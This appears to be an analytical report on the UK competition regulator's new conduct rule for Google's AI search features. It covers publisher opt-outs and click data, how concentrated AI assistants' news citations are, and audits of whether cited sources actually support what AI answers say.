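In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, gave Google's search business "strategic market status", which lets the CMA set rules of conduct for it. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (June 3, 2026) explains the first of these rules. Google must let websites withhold their content from its AI features, clearly and accurately attribute the content it does use, and give sites figures on how users engage with that content. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* also bars Google from penalising sites that opt out, for example by ranking them lower.

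Most of the rule took effect on December 3, 2026, but Google has until March 3, 2027 to let sites withhold individual pages. The rule covers AI answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the website is based.

Publishers asked for more data than the CMA required. Most often, they asked for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google replied that people move between the two, and that separate figures would be volatile and hard to compare over time. The CMA did not change its requirement, so Google can report one combined figure.

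Combined figures can mislead because the overall clickthrough rate can change even when neither feature's rate does. Suppose links in AI Overviews get two clicks per 100 impressions and links in AI Mode get one. If AI Mode's share of a site's impressions grows from 20% to 50%, the site's combined clickthrough rate falls from 1.8% to 1.5%. Volatility is a weak reason to withhold separate figures for each feature, since publishers could average the daily numbers over a month.

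The CMA and Google define the clickthrough rate differently. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* describe it as the percentage of users who click a link to the publisher after its content has appeared in an AI feature. Google divides clicks by impressions. If one person sees a gardening site's link in five answers and clicks it once, the rate is 100% by the CMA's wording and 20% by Google's. The CMA may not have intended this difference, but a rate based on users would have required Google to count people.

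The CMA had also proposed that Google publish measures of how factual its AI answers are. It dropped the proposal partly because Google's rivals wouldn't have to publish the same measures, which could disadvantage Google and would leave readers with nothing to compare its figures to. Google still has to explain how it checks factuality but doesn't have to publish an error rate.

Google can count the links it showed and the clicks they got, but even it may not be able to tell from its records which pages shaped an answer. An early draft of the CMA's guidance referred to content that made a "significant contribution" to a response. Google objected that this is inherently difficult to determine, and the CMA removed the phrase, citing the technical challenges.

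### A label for British clicks

Publishers also wanted to know whether visitors from AI answers stay and read or leave at once. The CMA decided that sites should judge this for themselves, so it required Google to identify which visits come from its AI features.

Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Added googsrc=ai-uk To UK Google Search AI Features* that Google now adds googsrc=ai-uk to the address when someone in the UK clicks a link in an AI Overview or AI Mode. Site owners can now use their analytics to distinguish these clicks from clicks on Google's ordinary results. They can compare how long the two groups of visitors stay, or how many subscribe, which would help check Google's claim that AI brings better clicks.

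Like ChatGPT's tag, the label stays in the address when people share it, so *Google's UK AI Click Tag Is Already Showing Up In Shared Links* (Southern, 2026) advises site owners to check the referrer too. A visit with the label and a google.com referrer probably came from Google's AI features, while one with the label alone may have come from a shared link.

### The first click figures

Google's December announcement covered clicks, searches grouped by topic and a metric called AI impression share, but only clicks and clickthrough rates were available on December 1 (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*).

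| Figure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Impressions by page, country, device and date | Available worldwide |
| Clicks and clickthrough rate | Rolling out worldwide |
| Searches grouped by topic | Announced |
| AI impression share | Announced |
| Separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode | Not provided |
| Number of people who saw an answer | Not provided |

According to Schwartz, Google says it can't show individual searches for privacy reasons, because so many are unique. Impression share could reveal more than the topics, depending on how Google defines it. If a site had 50,000 impressions and Google reported its share as 5%, there would be a million impressions in total, but the number of readers would still be unknown.

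The day after the release, *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) reported figures for ten sites. Together, the sites had 165 million impressions and about 250,000 clicks, a clickthrough rate of 0.15%. Rates for individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%.

One site accounted for 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks, so the overall click-through rate mostly reflects that site. Its rate works out at about 0.11%. The other nine sites together had roughly 12 million impressions and 79,000 clicks, a rate of about 0.66%, which is six times as high.

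Rates this low are plausible. Pew found that people clicked a link in the AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. If a summary has around ten links, that is roughly 0.1% per link.

Google presents the new data more favourably, saying that half of the sites that get impressions in its AI features every day have a higher clickthrough rate there than in Search overall. Schwartz also found a higher rate for AI features on his news site, Search Engine Roundtable, at 0.7% compared with 0.4% for Search overall. But *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reports an early check of ten sites in which the combined AI rate was less than half the rate for web search.

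These findings can all be true. Google's 50% counts a hobby blog the same as a national newspaper, so half of all sites could do better in AI features while most impressions go to sites that do worse. A site can also have a higher click-through rate in AI features without gaining from them. The randomised experiment found that ordinary links lose clicks when an AI Overview appears above them. This lowers the rate for Search overall, which can make AI links look better by comparison.

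*Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) covers a separate group of sites, many of them publishers. Between the two periods compared, AI impressions in Search rose on every site, while clickthrough rates fell on most. Google offered only the impressions until December, and a publisher with just those figures would have seen steady growth and might have expected more readers.

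The typical site in this group got a noticeable minority of its web search clicks through AI features. In Discover, AI features accounted for a large share of many publishers' impressions but a much smaller share of their clicks. People may have learned enough from the AI summaries that they didn't need to open the stories, or Google may have put the summaries on stories that few people would have opened anyway.

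It is also unclear which links Google counts. Some AI Overviews contain a Top Stories box, a row of news headlines that existed long before AI summaries. According to Wilson-Beales, Google doesn't say in its help pages whether clicks on those headlines count as AI clicks. If they do, a news site could have a good AI clickthrough rate even if almost nobody clicks the sources cited in the summary itself.

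Site owners have to read the AI figures in Search Console or export them by hand, because other software can't yet collect them automatically. A large sample of sites is therefore slow to assemble, and the early figures come from owners who happened to share theirs.

### What other companies release

Microsoft started reporting AI citations before Google did. Its Bing Webmaster Tools, the equivalent of Search Console for Bing, has included them since February, according to Wilson-Beales. Neither a citation count nor a site's share of citations measures how many people read the answers. A share also leaves out the number of answers, so a gardening site with 5% of the citations on lawn care could have appeared in 50 answers or 50,000.

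OpenAI's Signals data show what people use ChatGPT for, but not which websites its answers cite. The CMA's rule applies only to Google, so it gives websites no right to similar figures from OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity.

Many publishers pay for tools that put a set of prompts to AI assistants and record which sites appear. The results depend on the prompts, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how often users ask similar questions. Publishers can now partly check a tool by comparing its estimate of their site's visibility in Google's AI answers with the impressions recorded in Google Search Console. The two won't match exactly because they measure different things, but a tool that ranks a site's sections in the wrong order for Google probably shouldn't be trusted for ChatGPT either.

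### A site that opted out

Before Google released click data, one website opted out of Google's AI features and estimated that they had sent 21% of its clicks. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reported the estimate in November.

Such a test had only recently become practical. Until June, a site had no simple way to leave AI Overviews without also affecting its ordinary listings, according to Search Engine Journal. Google then introduced an opt-out switch in Search Console, and says that sites that use it get no traffic or impressions from its AI features, as quoted in EMARKETER's *Google’s UK-forced AI toggle gives publishers an opt-out without penalty*. So if nothing else changes, the clicks a site loses after opting out are the clicks that AI features had been sending.

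Something else may well change, though. The test also found a possible rise in clicks on the site's regular listings, which makes the arithmetic less simple:

**fall in total clicks = clicks AI features had sent − extra clicks on ordinary listings**

Suppose a hypothetical site gets 1,000 clicks a day from Google and 790 after opting out of its AI features, a loss of 210 clicks, or 21%. If ordinary listings gained 50 clicks at the same time, the AI features had been sending 260. Search Console's new figures show how many clicks come through AI features, but a site still has to opt out to learn how many it would lose overall.

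A news event, a holiday or a change in Google's rankings could also shift a site's clicks by several percent during the weeks of the test. The result from one site is weak evidence about others, because clickthrough rates differed about 53-fold among Schwartz's ten sites. In the randomised experiment, links inside AI Overviews received only about 8% of outside clicks. That figure excludes AI Mode, but it suggests that 21% is somewhat high.

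An opt-out test can't measure how much traffic websites lose to AI summaries, either. A site that opts out loses its link in the summary, but Google can still show the summary at the top of the page, with links to the site's competitors. The summary can still keep readers from clicking through to the site.

Page-level controls will allow better tests. From March, a publisher could withhold a random half of its articles from AI features and compare the clicks each half gets over the same weeks. Holidays and ranking changes would affect both halves about equally. Google might replace a withheld article with another from the same site, which would make the comparison less reliable. The result would still be much more convincing than a before-and-after figure.

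### Billions of clicks a week

Google's most prominent figure for AI traffic is that AI features in Search were sending "billions of clicks to websites every week". Nick Fox, a senior vice president, wrote this on LinkedIn, according to TechWyse's *Google Claims AI Search Features Send Billions of Weekly Clicks*. Google repeated the claim when it released the click data in December.

The number is probably true, but it is too vague to show what share of Search's clicks come from AI features. Google also says that Search as a whole sends billions of clicks a day. If "billions" means anything from 2 to 10 billion in both statements, Search sends between 14 and 70 billion clicks a week, and the share from AI features could be anywhere from about 3% to about 70%.

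The claim also leaves out the number of answers, so it doesn't show how often an answer leads someone to visit a website. Two billion clicks would be one for every ten answers if there were 20 billion answers, but only one for every hundred if there were 200 billion.

Some people who click a link in an AI answer would have reached the same website through an ordinary link without it, and others would have visited a different one. AI features could therefore send websites billions of clicks a week and still reduce the total they receive.

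A few monthly totals for each country would settle most disputes about scale. Google would need to publish how many AI answers it showed, how many different people saw them, how many had links and how many clicks those links received. The number of people would show the answers' reach, and the other totals would let readers convert "billions of clicks" into a rate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Microsoft could publish the same totals for their assistants without revealing anyone's questions.

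Besides those totals, Google would have to publish its own comparison of users with and without AI summaries to show how many clicks the summaries take away. It would have to include phones as well as computers, and repeat the comparison whenever the design changes.

The CMA is better placed than the public to get these numbers. Google must send it a compliance report every six months for the first year, with detailed metrics in a confidential version. Some publishers and trade groups wanted the reports to cover market outcomes such as trends in zero-click searches. The CMA's list of contents for the reports includes data on how many sites use the opt-out, but not the number of AI answers or of searches that end without a click. The CMA could still demand both numbers under its formal powers, though it might not be able to publish what it learns.

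## Which sources do assistants cite, and how concentrated are they?

AI assistants' news citations are concentrated on fewer outlets than readers' visits are. In a comparison covering thousands of news sites, citations were 1.2 to 2.1 times as concentrated as traffic, depending on the assistant. The true gap may be smaller, because a small sample makes citations look more concentrated than they are. Most citations go to other kinds of source, for which there is much less evidence.

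### Where citation data come from

Researchers can easily compare assistants' citations by asking each one the same questions, but the citations depend on the questions chosen. In the *Synthetic Sources?* audit, for example, ChatGPT averaged twice as many sources per answer on one topic as on another.

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 24,069 logged conversations from AI Search Arena, a website where people put their own questions to two AI models and choose the better answer. People who do this for fun are probably not typical users. The ten topics into which Yang sorted their questions included AI models and hypothetical fights between fictional characters.

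The results of commercial trackers also depend on which questions they ask. Ahrefs takes its questions from Google's "People Also Ask" suggestions. It keeps the full list secret, and the list leans towards English and the United States.

Citation data can include sources that traffic data miss. Solis compared the two for 40 large US commercial sites, using Semrush's lists of each site's top pages. Depending on the industry, 3–7% of citations went to pages that also had measurable visits from AI.

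### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition regulators use to judge mergers, is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market. It ranges from near 0, when many small firms split the market, to 10,000 for a monopoly.

Suppose four websites receive 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of an assistant's citations:

HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

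Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized websites that would produce the same HHI, which is 3.3 here. If one company bought the two smallest websites, the HHI by owner would be 40² + 30² + 30², or 3,400. Grouping websites by owner can raise the HHI but never lower it.

Mixing subjects has the opposite effect. Suppose one website gets half of an assistant's citations about gardening, another gets half of those about health, and thousands of tiny sites share the rest. Each subject has an HHI of about 2,500. If the two subjects are combined equally, each big website has a quarter of the citations, and the HHI drops to about 1,250. An assistant can therefore depend heavily on one source for each subject while its citations across a broad set of questions still look diverse.

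### News citations compared with readership

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) to compare the concentration of AI assistants' citations with that of news readership. Carragher and Carley identified the owners of 9,761 news sites from Wikipedia and Wikidata. They took traffic estimates from Similarweb and counts from Ahrefs of how often five AI systems cited each site. For each country and system, they divided the HHI of citations by the HHI of traffic to the same outlets. A ratio above 1 means that citations were more concentrated than readership.

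| AI system | By outlet | By owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

These are medians across 76 countries for outlets and 53 or 54 for owners, and many countries were exceptions. Grok's citations were no more concentrated than traffic in 25 of the 76 countries, and this was true even of Gemini's in 11.

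The assistants also favoured similar outlets. Carragher and Carley ranked each country's outlets by citations and by traffic, then compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relationship. A typical system's citation ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with the traffic ranking, and the most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 countries. Two systems' citation rankings had a correlation of 0.65 with each other. If traffic were all the two rankings had in common, that correlation would be about 0.26 (0.51 × 0.51).

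This could be a result of the questions rather than a shared preference for certain newspapers. Ahrefs drew its questions for all five systems from the same source, so if many were about money, every system would have been likely to cite the financial press.

The ratio of citation concentration to traffic concentration tended to be highest in countries where readers were spread over many owners (a correlation of −0.32). Carragher and Carley suggest that AI could therefore concentrate the more diverse markets the most. But traffic concentration is the ratio's denominator, so errors in Similarweb's traffic estimates could produce some of this pattern. If the estimates make a country's traffic look more evenly spread than it is, they lower its HHI and raise its ratio.

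### AI Overviews and the Paramount merger

In October 2026, Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. Carragher and Carley estimate that the merger raises the concentration of US news traffic by owner, measured by the HHI, by 9.9%. They compared this with a scenario in which all traffic from unpaid search results passes through AI Overviews and reaches news sites in proportion to the overviews' citations. In that scenario, concentration by owner would rise by 33.3% in the US and by 26.3% in the median country.

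The scenario is far from how people use Google now. Fewer than half of US searches show an overview, and even when one appears, most people who leave the results page click an ordinary link. The 33.3% is more useful as a rough guide to whose reporting people would get if they relied on overviews for everything they now search for.

A merger that puts CBS News and CNN under one owner lets that owner appoint the editors of both, while an outlet that gets more citations gains no control over its competitors' reporting. So although the two percentages use the same index, a given rise in it is probably more worrying when it comes from a merger.

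### State media in local languages

For questions in languages other than English, Carragher and Carley used AI Search Arena, where about 40% of prompts aren't in English. They selected prompts people had written in their own country's language and counted citations to that country's outlets. Assistants cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic.

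That ratio is high because commercial outlets got far fewer citations than their traffic would predict (0.61 times), while state-controlled outlets got almost exactly the predicted number (1.01 times). Assistants seem to under-cite large news sites in general, and state media were an exception.

The finding also comes mostly from Russia and China, which supplied 58% of the 2,961 citations. In China, assistants cited state outlets 1.37 times as often as the outlets' traffic would predict, but in Russia only 0.78 times. When each country counts equally, state outlets were cited more than their traffic would predict in seven of ten countries, which could easily be chance.

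Language has a clearer effect. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of citations to these countries' news sites when people asked in the local language, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. This can happen without a preference for governments, because a question in Russian will mostly bring up pages in Russian. But an audit using only English questions would miss this difference, and the Ahrefs data, which are mostly English, showed no preference for state media.

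### How much of the gap is real?

Assistants asked in English about Germany or Japan are likely to cite the few local outlets that publish in English, which would make their citations look concentrated. English-language outlets made up about 27% of the sites in the Ahrefs data but received 62% of the citations. To test whether this explained the result, Carragher and Carley repeated the comparison using only English-language outlets. Measured by outlet, citations were still 1.51 times as concentrated as traffic, compared with 1.68 times for all outlets in the same analysis. Measured by owner, the ratio stayed at 1.38. Language therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

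The ratios by owner are less reliable than those by outlet, because only 1,653 of the 4,584 cited news sites had a known owner. Some ownership records are also out of date. When the researchers compared their US records with a directory from Northwestern University, the owners matched for 73.5% of sites, though these sites had 91.9% of the traffic. Most mismatches came from recent sales that Wikipedia's editors hadn't yet recorded.

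Ahrefs' counts also give every citation equal weight, whether it is the first link under an answer or the tenth, and whether or not it supports the answer.

A more serious problem is that small samples inflate the HHI. If ten outlets are equally likely to appear and an assistant makes only ten citations, a few outlets will probably get two or three and several will get none. The citations will look concentrated even though the assistant has no favourites. For n independent citations, with the index on a scale of 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10,000, the expected result is:

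**expected index = H + (1 − H) ÷ n**

H is the true index, the sum of p² over all outlets, where p is an outlet's true share. An outlet's share in a sample varies around p by chance, with a variance of p(1 − p) ÷ n, so its squared share averages p² + p(1 − p) ÷ n. Adding this up over all outlets gives the formula.

| True HHI | Citations in the sample | Expected HHI | Ratio to the true HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
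| 500 | 20 | 975 | 1.95 |
| 500 | 100 | 595 | 1.19 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 510 | 1.02 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 2,400 | 1.20 |

Even if an assistant cited outlets exactly in proportion to their readership, 20 citations could appear almost twice as concentrated as traffic. This inflation is greatest where the true HHI is low, which is another possible reason the more diverse countries had higher ratios.

Carragher and Carley required at least ten cited outlets in each country, but that doesn't guarantee many citations. Their traffic figures represent far more visits, so the inflation affects the citation figures much more than the traffic figures. Statistical significance doesn't rule out this error, because it pushes every country in the same direction. Citations in the same answer also aren't independent, so the problem is worse than the formula suggests.

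A fair test would compare the HHI of the real citations with that of the same number of simulated citations, drawn at random in proportion to each outlet's traffic, rather than with the HHI of traffic itself. In countries with thousands of citations, the real ones would probably still be more concentrated, but the ratios in the table could shrink considerably.

### Twenty outlets with two thirds of the citations

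In spring 2025, Yang found that twenty outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, with Reuters getting 22.8% and the Associated Press 12.2%. Small sample size can't explain this concentration, because a sample of 7,643 citations inflates the concentration score by only about one point on the 10,000-point scale.

The top 20 outlets had much smaller shares in Google's models (31.9%) and Perplexity's (28.5%) than in OpenAI's. The published shares imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, of about 800 for OpenAI, equivalent to 12 outlets with equal shares, and only about 50 to 110 for Perplexity.

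Yang's own measure was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every outlet gets the same number of citations and close to 1 when a single outlet gets nearly all of them. OpenAI was the most concentrated on this measure too, at 0.83. But Perplexity (0.77) looked more concentrated than Google (0.69), although its top 20 outlets had a smaller share of citations. Perplexity cited 1,430 outlets, many of them only once or twice. These rarely cited outlets raise the Gini coefficient but have little effect on the HHI, so the HHI is the better guide to whether a few outlets dominate.

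ChatGPT looked much less unusual in Carragher and Carley's data, where its ratio was the second lowest of the five. Yang pooled citations worldwide, which favours international agencies such as Reuters, while Carragher and Carley compared outlets within each country. The OpenAI models in Yang's data were also versions of GPT-4o, which are now old.

Models from the same company cited very similar outlets, with much less overlap between companies. The most-cited outlet was the BBC for Perplexity and the Indian site indiatimes.com for Google's models.

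Between 14% and 26% of news citations went to left-leaning outlets, depending on the company, at most 1.2% went to right-leaning outlets, and the rest went to centrist ones. These labels are based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared an outlet's links on Twitter, so they describe the outlet's audience and don't show whether the cited article or the assistant's answer was slanted.

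In 1,534 comparisons between answers that both cited news, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the outlets had a detectable effect on which answer the site's users preferred.

### Wikipedia, Reddit, government and health

In Yang's data, 9% of citations went to news sites and 10% to social media. Another 60% went to sites that Yang didn't classify, because Yang sorted by hand only the 200 most cited of more than 83,000 sites. These overall shares mostly reflect Perplexity, which cited so many pages per answer that it supplied 70% of the citations. News made up 19% of OpenAI's citations and just under 8% for each of the other two companies.

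The figure for news also includes sites that most people wouldn't call news. Healthline, which publishes medical advice, was the seventh most-cited "news" site for Google's models. OpenAI's models cited Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, slightly more often than the Guardian. A study with a separate category for health would have reported a lower figure for news.

In Pew Research Center's study of Google searches in March 2025, Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together made up 15% of the sources in AI summaries and 17% of those in ordinary results. US government sites made up 6% of sources in the summaries, compared with 2% in ordinary results. News sites made up 5% in both.

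A combined share of 15% for three sites is very little concentration by the HHI. Even if one site had the whole 15%, it would add only 225 points to the index. But these searches covered all subjects together, and a single site could still dominate the answers on a particular disease or a minor historical figure.

Each source's share of citations can change quickly. Search Engine Land reported that many websites lost half of their visits from ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025 because it had begun to cite Wikipedia and Reddit more often. The report inferred this mainly from referrals, so the size of the shift in citations is unclear. A shift towards Reddit makes planted sources a bigger concern, since anyone can post there.

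More recent figures measure clicks rather than citations. Among the 1,000 most popular websites, research, government and reference sites got a larger share of their visits from chatbots than other kinds of sites did in September 2026, according to locaihost_data. Assistants may cite these sites more often, but people may also be more likely to open a source when they are writing an essay or filling in a tax form.

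When people ask about a product or service, assistants can cite the company that sells it. In Solis's sample of company websites, 28% of citations went to listings and category pages, 12% to guides and 10% to help pages. Many citations of Stripe, a payments company, were to articles such as one explaining what a promo code is. The sample contained only commercial sites, so it can't show how often assistants choose a company's own account over an independent one.

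### Few sources or few companies

If everyone used the same assistant, a fault in its model could affect everyone's answers, even if it cited thousands of websites. A mistake on Wikipedia could reach the users of fifty different companies' assistants if all of them relied on it.

ChatGPT is the largest assistant by every common measure, but its share depends heavily on what analysts count. In October 2026 it had 56.6% of web visits to the seven largest assistants, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which uses Similarweb's estimates. The seven assistants' shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of market concentration, of about 3,970, equivalent to 2.5 equal-sized assistants. A year earlier, the HHI was about 5,580, equivalent to 1.8 assistants.

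ChatGPT's share is much higher when app use is included. The marketing firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of web and app sessions across six assistants in September, and that no rival reached 10% (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). That implies an HHI of at least 6,500, equivalent to about 1.5 equally used assistants. Comparing these sessions with Similarweb's web visits suggests that apps account for about 90% of ChatGPT's sessions but about 70% of the other five assistants' combined sessions.

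However, counting sessions may exaggerate the importance of apps. Graphite explains that a web visit continues until the user has been inactive for 30 minutes, while an app session is a single period of use. Someone who checks ChatGPT three times in ten minutes could count as one visit on the web but three sessions in the app.

ChatGPT's lead is smaller when measured by number of users. The app-data company Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share of assistants' global users at 46.4% at the end of May, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. In Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), 44% of US adults said they used it, about nine in ten of those who used any chatbot. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) instead measures the visits that chatbots send to websites.

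| Measure | Period | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits, seven assistants (Momentic) | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Web and app sessions, six assistants (EconoTimes) | September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Global users (PYMNTS) | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| US adults who ever use it (Pew Research Center) | February 2026 | 44% | 24% | 6% |
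| Referrals to websites (Statcounter) | April 2026 | 76.9% | 9% | Not given |

The shares also vary by country and by type of website. Gemini narrowly led ChatGPT in Italy in September. In China, DeepSeek had 73% of visits among the seven assistants that Momentic tracks, but domestic assistants outside the seven are larger still. *Which AI chatbot does each industry depend on?* (locaihost_data, 2026) reports that ChatGPT supplied 83.5% of the AI referrals to the typical university site but only 39.6% at news sites.

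Few people regularly use a second assistant that might give them a different answer. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that 86% of Americans who used chatbot apps in the second quarter of 2026 regularly used only one. It counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month. Many more people have tried several. Pew found that 49% of adults used a chatbot, but its figures for individual chatbots add up to 116% of adults, so the average user named more than two.

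People who use a second assistant are also likely to choose one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. In 37 countries, people who visit any chatbot website almost always visit ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, according to the OECD.AI team's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*.

These market shares exclude AI Overviews, so they probably understate Google's share by a lot. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 14 billion a day. If a tenth of them showed an overview, that would be 1.4 billion overviews a day, which is within the range of 860 million to 1.75 billion informational answers that ChatGPT may give daily. In the US, far more than a tenth of searches show one, so Google may already give more AI answers to factual questions than OpenAI does.

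## Do the cited sources support what the assistant says?

The pages that AI assistants cite usually support what the assistants say, but exceptions are common. Audits in 2026 failed to find support for between 11% and about a third of claims or citations. The figures vary partly because the auditors checked different things.

### Four questions about a citation

Someone checking an answer can ask whether it is true, whether the linked page exists, whether the page supports the sentence, and whether the page is the original source of the information. Audits often combine these questions into one score, although an answer can do well on one and badly on another.

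In 2025, ChatGPT correctly stated that Francis became pope in March 2013, but its link led to a Wikipedia page about Yle, a Finnish broadcaster. The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a large study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Copilot accurately cited a 2023 Canadian news article when it wrote that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, but the article was out of date because Sweden joined in 2024. ChatGPT also linked to a Wikipedia article that doesn't exist, titled "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040", according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025).

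A page can support a sentence without being the original source. Gemini credited Wikipedia for a claim about Elon Musk that Wikipedia had taken from the French newspaper *Le Monde*. Some cited pages may also have been written by AI. In *Synthetic Sources?*, detection software flagged about 16% of the pages cited by four AI search products. Such a page might match the assistant's sentence perfectly and still repeat a mistake from elsewhere.

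Whether a statement is true can also depend on who is asking. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Several models presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A page about the rules in England could support such an answer, but the answer would still mislead a reader in Scotland.

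Readers can't tell much about an answer's accuracy from the presence of links. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* tested six chatbots, which cited something in 85–98% of their answers when asked for sources. Those that cited more often weren't clearly more accurate (a correlation of 0.31), though a sample of six is too small to detect anything but a very strong relationship.

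### Citation recall and precision

Two measures assess only whether citations support the assistant's statements. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

Suppose an assistant gives the person with the weedy lawn four statements and five links:

| Statement | Links | Do the pages support it? |
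|---|---|---|
| Dandelions grow back if part of the root stays in the soil | 1 and 2 | Both do |
| Weeds are easier to pull after rain | 3 | Yes |
| Vinegar kills weeds without harming grass | 4 and 5 | Neither does |
| Mowing too short helps weeds spread | None | No page to check |

The citations fully support two of the four statements, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the five links support their statement, so citation precision is 60%. Three of the four statements are true (75%), and the one about vinegar is false.

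An assistant can improve one score without improving the other. If it dropped links 4 and 5, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%. The reader would still get the bad advice about vinegar.

The scores also depend on how strictly the auditor matches links to statements. If the page behind link 1 mentions mowing, an auditor who checks every statement against every cited page would count the fourth statement as supported, and recall would be 75%.

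### What the broadcasters found

For the EBU and BBC study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%.

These percentages come from 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions. The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025 from the free versions of the assistants. 271 journalists rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the treatment of opinion, without seeing which assistant had written them. The options for each were "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" and "don't know". A significant accuracy problem was one that could materially mislead the reader. When minor problems are included, 81% of answers had at least one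 problem.

The last column below shows the share with significant factual errors, calculated from the study's published counts. It excludes misquotations, which the 20% figure includes.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst sourcing and the fewest serious factual errors. An answer with no links to specific pages counted as a serious sourcing problem, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no such links. So more than half of Gemini's serious sourcing problems were missing citations rather than citations that didn't support the text. Without Gemini, the overall rate of serious sourcing problems falls from 31% to 18%.

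The wording of the questions may have made Gemini look worse than it would in ordinary use. Each broadcaster began its questions with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". In 54% of its answers, Gemini used phrases like "according to CBC News" with no link, or with a link to a different organisation. The EBU suspects that Gemini was responding to the request, which few ordinary users would make.

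The questions were real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". The organisers started with popular searches by BBC audiences, added data from the EBU and kept the questions that most of the broadcasters had covered. They didn't try to trick the assistants. But there were only 30 questions, and the results varied a great deal between them. For example, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. With a different set of 30 questions, the overall figure could easily have been several points higher or lower.

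The journalists who rated the answers also had a stake in the result. Their employers want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, and the report calls on regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between companies, but the journalists still knew they were marking AI answers, often about their own organisation's work. Staff at each broadcaster checked that there was clear evidence for every significant problem, which should have removed some unfair ratings, but those staff had the same employers. Including some answers written by people would have shown how often the journalists found fault with those.

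The BBC had run a smaller study in December 2024. Between that study and the later one, the share of answers that the BBC itself rated as having a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with serious accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The 14-point drop is larger than chance would normally produce with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. But the organisers had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably contained less breaking news, which is hard for assistants. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect easier questions.

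These results come from old models, so they aren't a good guide to how often assistants get sources wrong now. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced by the time the study came out in October 2025. The same limitation applies to an even earlier 2025 test by Columbia University's Tow Center, which compared eight AI search engines and concluded that all of them were bad at citing news, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

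### Two audits of AI Overviews

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. They used an AI model to split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and to compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages:

- For 85% of claims, a cited page directly supported the claim.
- For 4%, the pages supported it in vaguer terms.
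- For 7%, no cited page mentioned it.
- For 3%, a cited page contradicted it.
- For 1%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

The last three groups make up the 11% that the researchers count as unsupported. One overview stated that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but its sources described the mission looping around the Moon without entering orbit. Another stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the website AXS, which none of its sources mentioned. The claim about tickets may well be true; the study checked only whether the cited sources supported it.

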